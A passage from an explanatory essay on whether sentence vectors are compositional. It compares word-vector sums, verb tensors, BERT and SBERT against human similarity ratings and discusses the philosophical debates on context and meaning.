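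The words also interact. In this example, the vector for "kittens" is (2, 0), so replacing "dogs" with "kittens" as the subject lowers the entry from 294 to 0. With "pursue", whose matrix has a 4 in the same place, the same replacement lowers the entry from 168 to 0. In a role-indexed sum, the two changes would have to be equal. But the sentence vector depends only on the three words and their grammatical roles, so it is fully compositional.

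Sums are a special case of this framework. If every noun vector has an extra entry that is always 1, a verb tensor can use it to pass on the subject and object vectors separately, without multiplying them together. Choosing between sums and tensors therefore means choosing how many interactions to allow, and allowing more requires storing more numbers. Edelstein and Reichart (2016), in *A Factorized Model for Transitive Verbs in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, note that with vectors of 100 numbers, a full tensor for one verb has a million entries. Full tensors for the 6,934 transitive verbs in their vocabulary would require almost seven billion numbers, while a sum needs about 700,000.

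### Which method agrees best with people?

Two collections of simple sentence pairs allow a comparison. In the first, the two sentences differ only in the verb. People find "report draw attention" similar to "report attract attention", but they don't find "man draw sword" similar to "man attract sword". In the second, all three words differ, as in "programme offer support" and "service provide help".

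Polajnar, Rimell and Clark (2014), in *Using Sentence Plausibility to Learn the Semantics of Transitive Verbs*, compared sums with verb matrices on both. They built some matrices by averaging the outer products of a verb's subjects and objects in Wikipedia. They trained others to tell plausible sentences such as "animals eat plants" from implausible ones such as "animals eat planets". Edelstein and Reichart ran a similar comparison with word2vec vectors and added a cheaper model of their own. For each noun in the vocabulary, it multiplies how typical that noun is as the verb's subject by how similar it is to the actual subject, and then does the same for objects. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings:

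| Study | Method | Only the verb differs | All three words differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polajnar and colleagues | Sum | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| | Best verb-matrix method | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Edelstein and Reichart | Sum | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| | Best earlier tensor model | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| | Their model, without grammatical data | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| | Their model | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Sums do best when all the words differ and worst when only the verb does. The algebra explains the poor result. In any additive encoder, including a role-indexed one,

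$$s(\text{man draw sword})-s(\text{man attract sword})=x(\text{draw})-x(\text{attract})$$

The nouns cancel, so the distance is the same for swords as for attention. A sum can rank pairs of verbs, but it can't detect that the nouns select different senses of "draw". (With cosines the nouns have a small effect, because they change the lengths of the vectors.)

The version without grammatical data uses word2vec similarity between noun and verb instead of a record of which nouns are typical subjects or objects of the verb. It still matches the best tensor model, so much of the improvement over sums comes from multiplying verb and noun information, not from knowledge of grammar.

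In 2021, Gamallo, de Prada Corral and Garcia, in *Comparing Dependency-based Compositional Models with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, added BERT-type encoders to the comparison. Their main measure averages two kinds of correlation with individual ratings, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. On the collection where only the verb differs, they report:

| Method | Score (× 100) |
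|---|---|
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 28.18 |
| word2vec vector of the verb alone | 35.49 |
| Verb's vector in unmodified BERT, larger version | 35.21 |
| Their syntax-based model | 46.79 |
| SBERT, smaller version | 49.06 |
| SBERT, larger version | 56.46 |
| Agreement among people | 74 |

Adding the nouns to the verb lowers the word2vec score, as one would expect if shared nouns contribute only noise. The larger SBERT model does much better than any method that ignores the nouns. This is good evidence that verbs and nouns interact in its vectors, but it doesn't prove it, because an additive encoder with better verb vectors could also score higher than 35. The highest score a sum could reach is easy to calculate by giving each pair of verbs its average human rating, whatever the nouns, and scoring the result.

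Before sentence training, BERT's contextual verb vector scored about the same as the static one, so context alone brought no gain. SBERT also had no advantage on two-word sentences such as "thought stray" and "thought roam", scoring 32.12 against the syntax-based model's 32.22. Both scores are far below the human figure of 66.

### What one can compute from an additive vector

As in the example of the open and closed door, a program can use a sum of word vectors to compute a judgement that depends on how the words combine. Whether it succeeds depends on the kind of program. Suppose that "dogs" is (1, 0), "cats" (−1, 0), "bark" (0, 1) and "meow" (0, −1), and that a program has to decide whether a sentence describes normal animal behaviour:

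| | bark | meow |
|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | (1, 1), normal | (1, −1), odd |
| **cats** | (−1, 1), odd | (−1, −1), normal |

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds the results, and labels a sentence "normal" if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold separates the normal sentences from the odd ones here. The two normal sentence vectors add up to (0, 0), and so do the two odd ones, so the classifier's totals for each pair must have the same sum. They couldn't if both normal sentences were above the threshold and both odd ones were at or below it. The same argument applies to additive vectors with any number of dimensions, because their interaction contrast (the sum of the normal vectors minus the sum of the odd ones) is always zero.

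A nonlinear classifier can tell normal sentences from odd ones with one multiplication, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for normal sentences and −1 for odd ones. A small neural network can also do this by adding the coordinates and checking whether the sum is far from zero.

Sentence vectors can therefore fit an additive model well and still carry relational meaning. If the vector is a role-indexed sum from which we can recover the subject, verb and object, a program can work out anything that follows from who did what to whom. However, the limit on linear readings does affect similarity search. If all the vectors have the same length, ranking sentences by their cosine with a fixed query is a linear reading, so no query could rank both normal sentences above both odd ones.

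The argument also provides a test for interactions, because a linear classifier can succeed on a crossed pattern like this one only if the vectors contain them. Dhar and colleagues trained linear classifiers on language models' internal vectors, and for two of the tasks the classifiers usually did best on the intermediate layers. But recognising the adjective could have been enough for those tasks, so the results don't establish interaction. Training the classifiers on labels that depend on the combination of adjective and noun would show in which layers interaction appears.

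The quality of an additive fit also does not reveal which rule produced the vectors. In the chasing example, the rule only multiplies, yet the best sum explains 94% of the variation among the four entries that changed with the subject (294 and 0 for "chase", 168 and 0 for "pursue"). In the table of barks and meows, a sum would explain none of the variation in a coordinate that marked normal behaviour, even though the subject and verb completely determine that coordinate. A poor fit can therefore occur with either perfect composition or arbitrary vectors, and telling them apart requires the test on held-out word pairs.

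### Are contextual vectors a threat to compositionality?

BERT's vector for "cat" depends on the rest of the sentence, which seems to conflict with building the sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes a similar tension in philosophy between compositionality, which works from the parts up, and the context principle, which works from the whole down. If the parts get their meanings from the whole, explaining the whole by its parts looks circular.

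Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that natural language itself provides evidence against the principle of compositionality. Green tea is more yellow than green, a green light gives permission, and a green card offers a path to citizenship. "Love" means something different in "Mosquitoes love the girl" and "The girl loves mosquitoes". They propose that speakers know a vast network of constructions, which are learned patterns whose slots influence how we interpret the words that fill them. For example, the pattern in "three rest stops ago" leads us to interpret rest stops as a measure of time. On this view, a model that breaks the rules of composition may be behaving as people do.

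Their argument is strongest for expressions such as "green card", which need their own entry in any theory. It is weaker for "love", because a verb tensor can follow a general rule and still give different results for mosquitoes and girls. Context dependence is a problem for additivity in both cases, but it is a problem for compositionality only when no reasonably simple function can account for it.

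The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general reply, which distinguishes a word's standing meaning, fixed by convention, from its occasion meaning in a particular use. John Searle observed that cutting grass is a different sort of activity from cutting a cake. A counterexample to compositionality for occasion meanings would need an expression whose meaning changes while the occasion meanings of all its parts stay the same, but in Searle's example the occasion meaning of "cut" may change too.

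This defence holds trivially for BERT with mean pooling, because the contextual vectors determine the sentence vector by definition and each already contains information from the entire sentence. Compositionality is supposed to help explain how people understand new sentences, but the encyclopedia notes that such explanations also rely on most words keeping the same meaning across contexts, which contextual vectors don't provide.

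The alternative is to look for the parts in the network's input layer. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, treats the static input vectors as standing meanings, which attention then adjusts to the context. Radical contextualists hold that standing meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a sentence expresses, while semantic minimalists defend stable meanings for both words and sentences. Grindrod places the transformer between these views because it has a stable vector for every word, but that vector almost never reaches the output unchanged.

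On this view, the static vectors are the parts and the network is the combining function, so word meaning doesn't depend on the sentence. Grindrod finds no equally stable sentence meaning in a transformer, because the vectors for "Birds fly" change if another sentence comes before it. This problem doesn't arise when SBERT processes one sentence at a time, because "Birds fly" then always has the same vector.

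The static vectors should contain meaning if this account is to be more than a formality. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "cattle", "cow" and "bike", while "rock" lies between stones and pop music. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted RoBERTa's 50,265 static vectors into 200 clusters. They set aside 74, mostly because these held symbols or fragments of words, and found that 67 of the rest clearly grouped words by meaning, such as clothing, body parts or smells. They conclude that the static vectors are not mere placeholders. A blog post, *LLMs and meaning (again)*, questions whether closeness inside a transformer has anything to do with similarity of meaning, and says that a chatbot's success is not enough evidence. The clusters partly answer this objection because they come from the static vectors themselves, but two people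 judged by eye what each cluster had in common.

Models whose input vectors have no meaning raise a harder objection. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) gives each token a fixed vector derived from an image of its written form and never trains these vectors. The models still learn to handle meaning, and the paper concludes that meaning arises in the network and not in its inputs. This shows that a transformer can work without meaningful input vectors, perhaps because its early layers learn to look up a meaning for each written form, but it doesn't show that BERT's static vectors lack meaning.

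Strictly, compositionality doesn't require the inputs to be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle would allow the meanings of simple expressions to be tables and chairs. But if the parts can be anything and the combining function can be a network with 110 million weights, then every encoder that always gives the same sentence the same vector is compositional, and Zadrozny's objection applies again. To avoid this, the account needs some limit on what the network does to its inputs.

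Additivity is one such limit. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a word must contribute approximately the same thing to every expression that contains it. A role-indexed sum is a strict version of this requirement for vectors, and the vectors of the thousand sentences come fairly close to meeting it. However, a word can make the same contribution to the vector without making the same contribution to the meaning. In Liu and Neubig's tests, a weighted sum fitted idioms about as well as it fitted literal phrases.
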